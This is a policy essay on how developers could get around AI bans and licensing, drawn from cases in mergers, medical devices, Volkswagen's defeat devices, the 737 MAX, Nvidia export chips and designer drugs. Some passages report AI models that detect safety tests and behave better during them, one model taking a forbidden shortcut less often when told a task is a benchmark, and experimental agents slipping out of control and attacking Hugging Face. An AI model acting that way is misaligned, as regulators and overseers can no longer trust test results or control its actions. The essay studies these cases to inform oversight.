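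That rule depends on control, since an affiliate is a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* suggests that affiliates could include major investors, in which case the law would reach some startups with no revenue but a very rich backer. But a major investor doesn't necessarily have control. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft, which had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, had material influence over its policy but did not control it. A law could use the lower standard of material influence, or count as an affiliate anyone who supplies most of a developer's money or computing.

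A developer might also try to avoid a law by hiring a contractor to build its model. This does not work in the EU, where a provider includes a company that "has an AI system or a general-purpose AI model developed" and then markets it under its own name. California's phrase "initiated the training of" might also cover a company that orders a model from a contractor, but this is less certain. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. Contracting out more of the work would therefore leave fewer people with that protection, which could make violations harder to detect.

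Companies already argue about roles like these. Under EU privacy law, most duties fall on whoever controls the data. Yew and colleagues cite Microsoft's argument that schools using its products, not Microsoft, had to tell students what happened to their data. The general fix is to make everyone who knowingly helps build a forbidden system responsible for it, so a developer gains nothing by handing a task to someone else.

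### Licence-and-hire deals

Merger law provides the best evidence that AI companies can get what they want without triggering a law. American law requires companies to notify the government before large purchases of shares or assets, but getting a non-exclusive licence or hiring people generally doesn't count as an asset purchase.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of the AI company Inflection and most of its staff, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly for a non-exclusive licence to its models. Buying Inflection at that price would normally have required notifying antitrust regulators, since the threshold that year was $119.5 million. Inflection remained formally independent, but Microsoft had gained much of what made it valuable.

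Three European regulators decided that the deal amounted to a merger. The CMA did so in September 2024, treating the team, its know-how and the licence as part of a business that had changed hands. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but Inflection's revenue was below the EU's threshold. Seven member states had asked the Commission to investigate anyway, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. Germany's competition authority agreed that the deal was a merger but could not review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

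Amazon made a similar deal in June 2024, when it hired Adept's leaders and licensed the company's technology. Google did the same with Character.AI that August, reportedly for $2.7 billion, and with the coding company Windsurf in July 2025 for about $2.4 billion. American regulators reportedly made inquiries about the Microsoft, Amazon and Character.AI deals, but had not publicly challenged any of them by the end of 2025.

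The companies may have chosen this structure for reasons other than avoiding review. Hiring a team is faster than buying a company, and the buyer doesn't take on unwanted customers and debts. The European decisions are still encouraging for people who draft AI laws. The CMA could look past the form of the deal because British law uses a broad standard, whether two businesses have ceased to be distinct. The Commission and the German authority also looked past the form, but precise rules about revenue and territory stopped them.

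A developer under a ban or a licence could use the same structure to move its work to a company with fewer obligations. New York's law would not necessarily require it to disclose the move. Large developers there must renew their disclosure statements every two years, after a material change to the information in them, or "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred", and licensing a model to another company does not transfer ownership. The superintelligence bill's charters could have the same weakness if they bind only the company that receives one. To prevent this, a law could require approval before a developer gives another company its model's weights, the right to use them, or most of the team that built them. The law could also make the other company take on the developer's obligations.

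## Can a developer hold a licence or pass a safety test without meeting its purpose?

A developer that finds no useful gap in a law's wording may apply for a licence. A licence doesn't guarantee that the system will be safe, because approval depends on what the regulator can check. Companies in other industries have won approval for products that regulators would have rejected, or at least examined much more closely, if they had understood the products.

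### How licensing works

A licensing regime usually has three steps besides the application and approval described earlier. Someone decides whether a project needs a licence, the company or an outside laboratory tests the product, and the company reports later changes, some of which need new approval.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a licensing regime could grow out of simple reporting duties. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment before each one. The assessment could be a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear plant operators already make. Eventually a developer might need approval before training, as companies do before launching a rocket. Auditors would check data centers for unreported runs, and after independent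 tests the regulator would decide whether a model could be released. A company that refused to take part could lose the right to accumulate advanced chips.

Belfield expected only a few companies to need approval, each once or twice a year. That estimate now looks too low. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. A regulator with too many applications has to take shortcuts, such as trusting the applicant's description of a project or reviewing only what is new. Licensing has often failed where regulators took these shortcuts.

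### Who decides whether a project needs approval?

Some virologists make viruses more dangerous or contagious to study them. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with a review by the Department of Health and Human Services. The review covered research "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This roughly means a germ that scientists have made more contagious or virulent and that could spread widely and make people very ill. The agency paying for the research decided which projects met this definition, and it sent the department only a handful.

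The best-known dispute involved EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that used part of a National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant to pay for research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH officials asked whether the planned experiments fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that they didn't, because the viruses it wanted to alter were only distantly related to SARS and nobody had shown that they could infect people. The NIH agreed, but told the researchers to stop and report immediately if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

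In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. The NIH told Congress in October 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth denied. But the NIH said the experiment had never met the definition of research that required stricter review. Senator Rand Paul accused the agency of funding "gain-of-function" research, as this kind of work is commonly called. Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute that had awarded the grant, denied it. Their disagreement came largely from using different definitions. The NIH says the viruses in the study were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source. The US health department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years in January 2025, and that May President Trump ordered a new pause on such research and a new policy.

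The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2023 that officials had no standard for what was "reasonably anticipated". Requiring a licence for AI systems "reasonably expected" to reach AGI would cause similar disputes over what the phrase covers, and the developer would know far more than the regulator about what to expect from its system.

The tenfold limit was a better idea, since a researcher can measure viral growth during an experiment. An AI licence could similarly require a developer to stop training and report if a model's abilities exceeded the forecast in the licence application. However, the limit relied on EcoHealth to report its own results. An AI regulator should receive the test results directly and decide borderline cases itself.

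### Approval by resemblance

Most medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews reach the market by a fast route under section 510(k) of the food and drug law. The FDA clears a new device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The company usually doesn't need a clinical trial. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court noted that these reviews focused on equivalence, not safety, and took the FDA an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 hours for a full review.

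Clearing a device because it is similar to an earlier one is sensible for a slightly different thermometer, but it worked badly for an artificial hip that the FDA cleared in 2005 for DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson. The hip had a metal ball moving inside a metal cup, and DePuy had not tested it in a clinical trial. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, traced the chain of claimed similarity behind it through 95 earlier devices. DePuy recalled the hip and a related implant in August 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one of them. About one in eight needed a second operation within five years. In 2013 DePuy agreed to pay roughly $2.5 billion to settle about 8,000 American claims, and in 2016 the FDA began requiring full approval for metal-on-metal hips.

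AI developers would find a similar route, in which a new model is cleared because it resembles approved ones, very useful because they often build new models from old ones. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the model as combining one earlier model's coding performance with another's reasoning and professional knowledge. That is an ordinary product description, but with little editing a developer could use it to apply for this kind of clearance.

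Small differences also add up. Suppose a regulator waives full review for any model that scores no more than 20% higher than the last one it cleared. After ten steps, the score could be about 6.2 times the original (1.2^10). A regulator can prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had a full review. It can also approve certain changes in advance, as Congress has let the FDA do since 2022. A company can update medical software within a plan the FDA has already accepted, but must apply again for any change outside it.

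### Volkswagen's emissions software

Regulators who require tests can still get misleading results. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized the conditions of the official laboratory test. The emissions controls worked fully during the test but much less well on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 590,000 cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide had this kind of software.

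The US Clean Air Act had long banned "defeat devices". Under the regulations, these include any undisclosed feature that weakens emissions controls in normal driving, with narrow exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. Manufacturers must also list and justify every feature that adjusts the controls when they apply for a certificate. This duty made creative compliance difficult. Volkswagen had to lie to the regulator to install the software, which is evasion.

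The ban did not help anyone find the software, though. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem in 2014 by using portable equipment to measure two Volkswagens' emissions on real roads. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults. It admitted the truth in September 2015, only after regulators said they would not certify its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. The company pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, most of it for car owners. Two employees went to prison in the United States.

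European law had a similar ban, but some carmakers relied on its exception for protecting the engine. Their software reduced emissions controls outside a range of temperatures, which in one Volkswagen case was 15 to 33 degrees Celsius. Much of Europe is below 15 degrees for most of the year. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice limited the exception to preventing sudden and exceptional damage. In 2022, it ruled that a device that has to operate for most of the year under normal driving conditions cannot qualify.

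An AI law could copy the duty to disclose by requiring a developer to list every way in which the model it submits for testing differs from the one its customers or staff will use, including differences in safeguards and inference compute. An exception for security or reliability would need the same narrow wording that the European court eventually gave the exception for engines.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

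The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified Boeing's 737 in 1967. When Boeing designed the 737 MAX in the 2010s, it applied to amend the existing certificate, as American rules allow. The FAA then concentrated on what had changed, and some unchanged parts could meet older standards. Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA did much of the checking.

The Boeing 737 MAX's larger engines affected how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing had commercial reasons to make the MAX seem as much like the older 737 as possible. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots who already flew the 737 needed simulator training for the MAX.

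During development, Boeing raised the amount MCAS could move part of the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the FAA, and that key FAA engineers didn't know about it. MCAS also relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people, and the FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months.

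In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines. Of that, $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. A jury acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged. The Justice Department later said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, but settled with the company again in 2025, and a judge dismissed the charge against Boeing that November.

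The amended certificate and the delegated checks were legal, but they made Boeing's illegal deception easier because few people at the FAA were looking at the whole aircraft. An AI regulator would also be under great pressure to delegate, since most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. A law that Congress passed in December 2020 suggests some limits. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and it requires the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and to examine new critical features before delegating checks on them.

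### Can anyone trust an AI safety test?

AI developers already tailor models to tests. In April 2025 Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models. But Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. When LMArena tested the version the public could download, it placed 32nd. LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had also privately tested 27 versions on the site before the release, which allowed it to publish only the best result. Meta denied training its models on test questions.

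Developers currently want their models to score high, but under a ban on AGI, a company that had to show its model was below a forbidden level would want low scores. This is a harder problem for a regulator, because a high score is usually evidence that a model can do something, whereas a low score may only mean that nobody tried hard to get a better one. A licensing law should therefore require independent testers to look for a model's best performance, and should give them enough time and computing power to find it.

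Models can also make tests misleading. Hsu and Arnesen note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) that models often detect that they are being tested, infer what the test is for and occasionally change their behavior in response. Chow reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. Monitoring a model in use cannot easily replace testing it. Monitors commonly read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the British government's AI Security Institute finds in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

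Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, in one direction if the explanation was right and in the other if it was wrong. A regulator relying on such tests could therefore reject a safe model as well as approve a dangerous one.

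A more worrying result comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which tested Anthropic's models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the instructions said the task was part of a benchmark. The earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task. But the behaviour is close to that of Volkswagen's cars, which cut their emissions when they detected a test, although Anthropic, unlike Volkswagen, may not have intended it.

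A law against AI defeat devices should therefore not require proof that a developer meant to deceive anyone. The American rule on cars is a good example to follow because it defines a defeat device by what it does in normal driving. For AI, the regulator could compare a model's test results with records of its actual use and suspend the licence if they differed too much. OpenAI has begun to track this gap for its own models, according to Hsu and Arnesen. But the comparison is only possible once people are using a model, so it would be little help in deciding whether to allow a first training run.

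### Safety rules that companies write for themselves

California's SB 53 avoids some of these problems by holding each large developer to its own safety framework, so the state has to decide what the company promised rather than what is safe.

The first public dispute about this began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity, though the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, pointed out that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53.

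OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

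The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no court has ruled on the dispute. Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the law has a weakness, because a company can limit its obligations by interpreting rules it wrote itself. OpenAI found its own rule ambiguous and published its preferred interpretation in the safety report released with the model.

A second dispute concerned a framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra and assessed them under an older framework that has no category for loss of control. OpenAI again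 said it was confident in its compliance, and described the older framework as the foundation of its approach. The law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

SB 53 was of little use in July, when OpenAI's experimental agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definition of a critical incident probably explains why. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

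California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, and his office announced a subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites on its first page the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and court orders to end the alleged practices. OpenAI has said it is isolating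 its tests better and adding monitoring.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately leaves them off during training and experiments. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If this one is true, a licensing regulator that tested only the version intended for release would have examined a safer system than the one that attacked Hugging Face.

Companies that write their own rules also have a reason to promise less, because a detailed framework gives them more promises to break than a vague one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. Legislators could reduce this problem by setting minimum contents for frameworks and having a regulator approve both the framework and any weakening of it. They could also borrow a rule from contract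 law, under which courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to clear up the ambiguity before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The case for licensing

Aviation is the strongest example of licensing working, despite the 737 MAX. Regulators license aircraft designs, factories, airlines, pilots and mechanics. Barnett and Reig Torra, two researchers at MIT, estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight was about 1 in 13.7 million worldwide between 2018 and 2022, compared with 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. Licensing is only part of the explanation, since better engines and navigation also contributed and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes.

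Nuclear power has a good safety record too. *Our World in Data*, a research site, estimates that it causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. An American company needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's permission before it starts to build a reactor, and a law on AGI would need the same kind of licence. The commission approved no new power reactors from 1978 until 2012. High costs and weak demand were important reasons, but supporters of nuclear power also blame slow and expensive licensing. People who want to stop AGI might see such delays as a reason to require licences.

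Aviation and nuclear power learned much from accidents. Investigators can usually recover a crashed plane's flight recorders, and the FAA can ground a design while the manufacturer fixes it. After an accident with AGI, a regulator might not be able to correct the mistake. Engineers can also calculate many of the ways a wing or a reactor might fail, but nobody can yet do this for a frontier model. If a licensing law required regulators to be as sure of an AI system as they are of an airliner, they could not honestly approve any AI system today, and the law would have much the same effect as a ban.

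Even a weaker licence would give the regulator more leverage than a disclosure law does, because the company would need the regulator's approval. West Virginia University's emissions measurements embarrassed Volkswagen, but the company confessed only when it could not get certificates for the next model year's cars. A developer that needed approval for its next training run would have a similar reason to answer questions about its last one.

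## What happened when other products were redesigned to escape a ban?

A company that can't get a licence for a product may redesign it so that it no longer needs one. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has done this repeatedly since the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022. The export rules set numerical limits, and Nvidia sold its new chips openly, so it is fairly easy to work out how long each redesign took and how long the government took to respond. Drug makers, gun makers and governments with chemical weapons programs have also looked for products that a ban doesn't cover, and legislators have tried several kinds of wording to stop them.

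### Nvidia's chips for China

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released the first rule on October 7, 2022, to slow China's military modernization. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required exporters to get a licence to send China any chip that reached two limits at once, and the bureau would normally refuse. The first limit was 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. The second was 4,800 for processing power, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip could perform each second, in trillions, by the length of each operation in bits.

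Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. In early November 2022, a month after the rule, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia had a head start because the government had told it in late August that it needed licences to sell the A100 to China. In March 2023 Nvidia added the H800, a similar version of the newer H100. The H800 scored about 15,800 for processing, more than three times the limit, but was legal because it exchanged data too slowly for the rule to cover it.

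The bureau's rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted transfer speed, so Nvidia could not comply by slowing a chip down with software that a customer could remove. The rule did not cover chips that were permanently slower. The phrase "programmable to have" resembles the "easily modified" wording in the first summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

A slow connection matters because developers divide a large training run among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. But good engineers can partly make up for it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication. V3 came out in December 2024, matched some of the best American models of the time on many tests, and became the basis for R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous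 a month later. By the usual formula, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that four other Chinese companies, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, had ordered about $1 billion of A800s for delivery that year, and $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024.

The Bureau of Industry and Security released a revised rule on October 17, 2023, just over a year after the first. It had learned that other chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the new version dropped the limit on transfer speed and restricted any data center chip that scored 4,800 or more for processing. This covered both the A800 and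 the H800.

The bureau also anticipated that a company might make chips that each scored below 4,800 and sell customers more of them. So it added a limit on performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip scoring 1,600 would now need a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. For some less powerful chips, exporters could notify the bureau instead of applying for a licence, and the bureau would have 25 days to object.

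Nvidia's next chip, the H20, avoided even the notification requirement. Chips of its density required notification at scores of 2,400 or more, and the H20 scored 2,368. Chips with lower scores required it at densities of 3.2 or more, and the H20's was about 2.9. Nvidia stayed below both thresholds by using a chip as big as the H100 with much of its circuitry turned off. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* describes the H20 as engineered to fall squarely within the permitted zone. The trade press reported Nvidia's plans less than a month after the new rule, and Chinese customers received the chip in 2024.

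| Chip | Processing score | Transfer speed (gigabytes a second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Legal | Restricted |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Legal | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Legal | Legal until April 2025 |

Since the government no longer limited transfer speed, Nvidia gave the H20 the same transfer speed as the H100, along with faster memory. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's processing power and was much worse for training. But memory speed often matters more when a finished model answers questions, and the research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that the H20 could run a large language model over 20% faster than the H100. The arrival of reasoning systems in 2024 made this advantage more valuable. The bureau had written its limits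 with training in mind, like the legislators who leave inference compute out of their thresholds for models.

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies against redesigning a chip to fit just under a limit. "I'm going to control it the very next day," she said. But Nvidia's H20, one such chip, remained legal for 16 more months. On April 9, 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or transfer speed. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter.

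The A800 and H800 were therefore on the market for most of a year, and the H20 for longer. Nvidia took about a month to offer or plan each new chip, while the government took 12 months to respond to the first redesign and almost 18 to respond to the second. One reason is that Nvidia had to meet a few numerical limits, whereas officials had to study a new chip's effects, consult other agencies and answer industry's objections.

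Some of these objections made the rules easier to design around. The 2022 rule had a catch-all for products elsewhere on the export list that matched the restricted chips' performance. Companies complained that they could not tell what it covered, and in 2023 the bureau replaced it with additions to nine specific categories. This made compliance easier, but a new kind of product might not fit any of the nine. McBarnet found that companies that disliked broad accounting standards also pressed for more detail.

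The controls still had some effect, because companies could get around them only by making much worse chips. Each redesign gave up more performance than the last. The A800 lost a third of the A100's transfer speed, while the H20 lost about 85% of the H100's processing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips.

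The government then loosened the limits itself. Three months after blocking the H20, it said it would approve licences for the chip. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power.

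The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. To qualify, chips must have a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. They must also pass through the United States for laboratory testing and would presumably face a 25% tariff there, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by February 24, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Although better drafting could have stopped the A800, a government can still decide to relax its own ban.

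### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese developer could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on them in another country's data center. Renting an H100 in Malaysia can be as useful for training a model as owning one in Beijing. The bureau had advised in 2009 that selling computing over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. That advice made sense when the main concern was where the equipment was.

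Officials knew about this gap by October 2023. In a rule published that month, they cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centers outside China. The bureau responded to the purchases by requiring a licence for chips sold to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, but it only asked for comments on rented chips.

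The bureau had to restate even the rule on purchases, issuing guidance on May 31, 2026, that a licence was still necessary when the buyer was the foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. Quartz reports that the question was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to get advanced chips. The administration had added to the confusion a year earlier, when it stopped enforcing a broader Biden-era rule on chips and model weights.

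The bureau restricted remote access in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, more than three years after it described the problem. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is a combined processing score of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

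The rule closes several gaps that would also matter for a ban on AGI. The limit applies to "linked data centers" that work as a unit, so a company can't escape it by dividing its chips among several buildings. It also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it bought lawfully, and when someone builds American chips into a foreign product.

However, the rule may not cover a customer that rents a smaller amount of computing power from each of several unconnected companies. This would be little use for a single large training run, but it could be enough to run finished models or many small experiments. The obvious fix is to count each customer's total use across all providers, but the providers would then have to share customer information. Stan (2026) also reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the recommendation systems of online shops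 and social media companies are exempt. Somebody will have to check that customers who claim this exemption are really running recommendation systems.

Existing data centers have 90 days to get a licence, until mid-February 2027. Grace periods like this are fair to businesses, but they give customers time to finish what they are doing. In 2023 the bureau defended putting most of its first rule into effect within two weeks, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. A developer with six months' notice of a ban on AGI would have a similar reason to hurry.

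*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. If any went there illegally, that was a failure of enforcement, and rewriting the definition of a restricted chip would not have prevented it.

### Designer drugs

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 originally covered only the drugs listed in its five schedules, so a chemist could change a few atoms of a listed drug and make a new one that was legal until the government added it. By the early 1980s, underground laboratories were selling several modified versions of fentanyl, a powerful painkiller. New drugs can appear quickly in a busy market, and in 2014 the EU's drug monitoring agency learned of 101 that it had not seen before, about two a week.

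Congress responded in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. It covers a drug with a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in one of the two strictest schedules. As most courts read the law, the drug must also have a similar or stronger effect on the user, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. The law bans such a drug only if the seller intends it for human consumption, so sellers labeled their products as bath salts or plant food and added "not for human consumption".

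Prosecutors could often prove that a drug labeled as plant food was meant for human consumption, since few people would pay $30 a gram for plant food. It was harder to prove that the drug was similar enough to a listed one. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado threw out charges over a drug called AET, partly because chemists disagreed about whether its structure was substantially similar to that of a listed drug, and even about how to judge similarity. Each new drug could require another argument between experts, and one jury's verdict did not bind the next.

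Prosecutors must also prove what the seller knew. Stephen McFadden sold bath salts to a shop in Charlottesville, Virginia, and argued that he did not know they were analogues. The Supreme Court held in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) that prosecutors could prove knowledge by showing that the defendant knew the product was illegal, even if he did not know what was in it. Alternatively, they could show that he knew which substance it was and the features that made it an analogue, even if he did not know it was illegal.

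A law on AGI with the same requirement would reward a developer for not finding out what its model could do. Unlike chemists, who know what they are making, AI developers often discover a model's abilities only by testing it. The law would need a separate duty to test, so that a developer could not use ignorance as a defense.

For fentanyl, the government eventually replaced the "substantially similar" test, which juries had to interpret, with a chemical definition that a laboratory can apply. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned all drugs that differ from fentanyl in any of five specified ways, including drugs no one had made yet. Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025.

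The ban seems to have worked on the drugs it covered. The Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that law enforcement encounters with these fentanyl relatives fell by about 90% between 2016–2017 and 2018–2019. China's class-wide ban in May 2019 probably helped. But traffickers could still sell ordinary illegal fentanyl, so they had little need for new versions, and American deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 28,500 in 2017 to about 56,500 in 2020. Some dealers have since turned to nitazenes, a separate family of opioids that the ban's definition doesn't include. Scientists also objected that the ban covers substances that might be harmless or medically useful, and makes them harder to study.

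Britain went further with its Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which banned the supply of almost anything that affects a person's mental state by stimulating or depressing the nervous system. The act exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. Chemists could no longer escape the ban by changing a molecule, since any drug worth selling would still affect the mind. This is close to the suggestion that a law should ban every AI system except those whose developers can show they are incapable.

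The act quickly ended open sales, and more than 300 shops had stopped selling the drugs within about six months. According to a government survey, the share of adults in England and Wales who had used one in the past year fell from 0.7% to 0.4%. But a 2018 Home Office review found that street dealers had taken over much of the trade and that use remained a problem among homeless people and prisoners. Deaths involving these drugs in England and Wales fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018.

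The exemptions also led to legal disputes. In 2017 two trials over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed because the gas is also a medicine, and medicines were exempt. The Court of Appeal ruled a few months later that canisters sold for recreation did not qualify as medicine. An AI law as broad as this one would produce many more such disputes, because most AI systems have legitimate uses.

### Guns and gun parts

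The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 banned some guns by name and others by their features. A semiautomatic rifle, which fires once for each pull of the trigger, was illegal if it had a detachable magazine and at least two of five features: a folding stock, a prominent pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash suppressor (or a barrel threaded to take one) and a grenade launcher. Manufacturers removed enough features to comply. Colt, for example, sold a version of its AR-15 that had no bayonet mount or flash suppressor but fired the same bullets at the same rate as the original.

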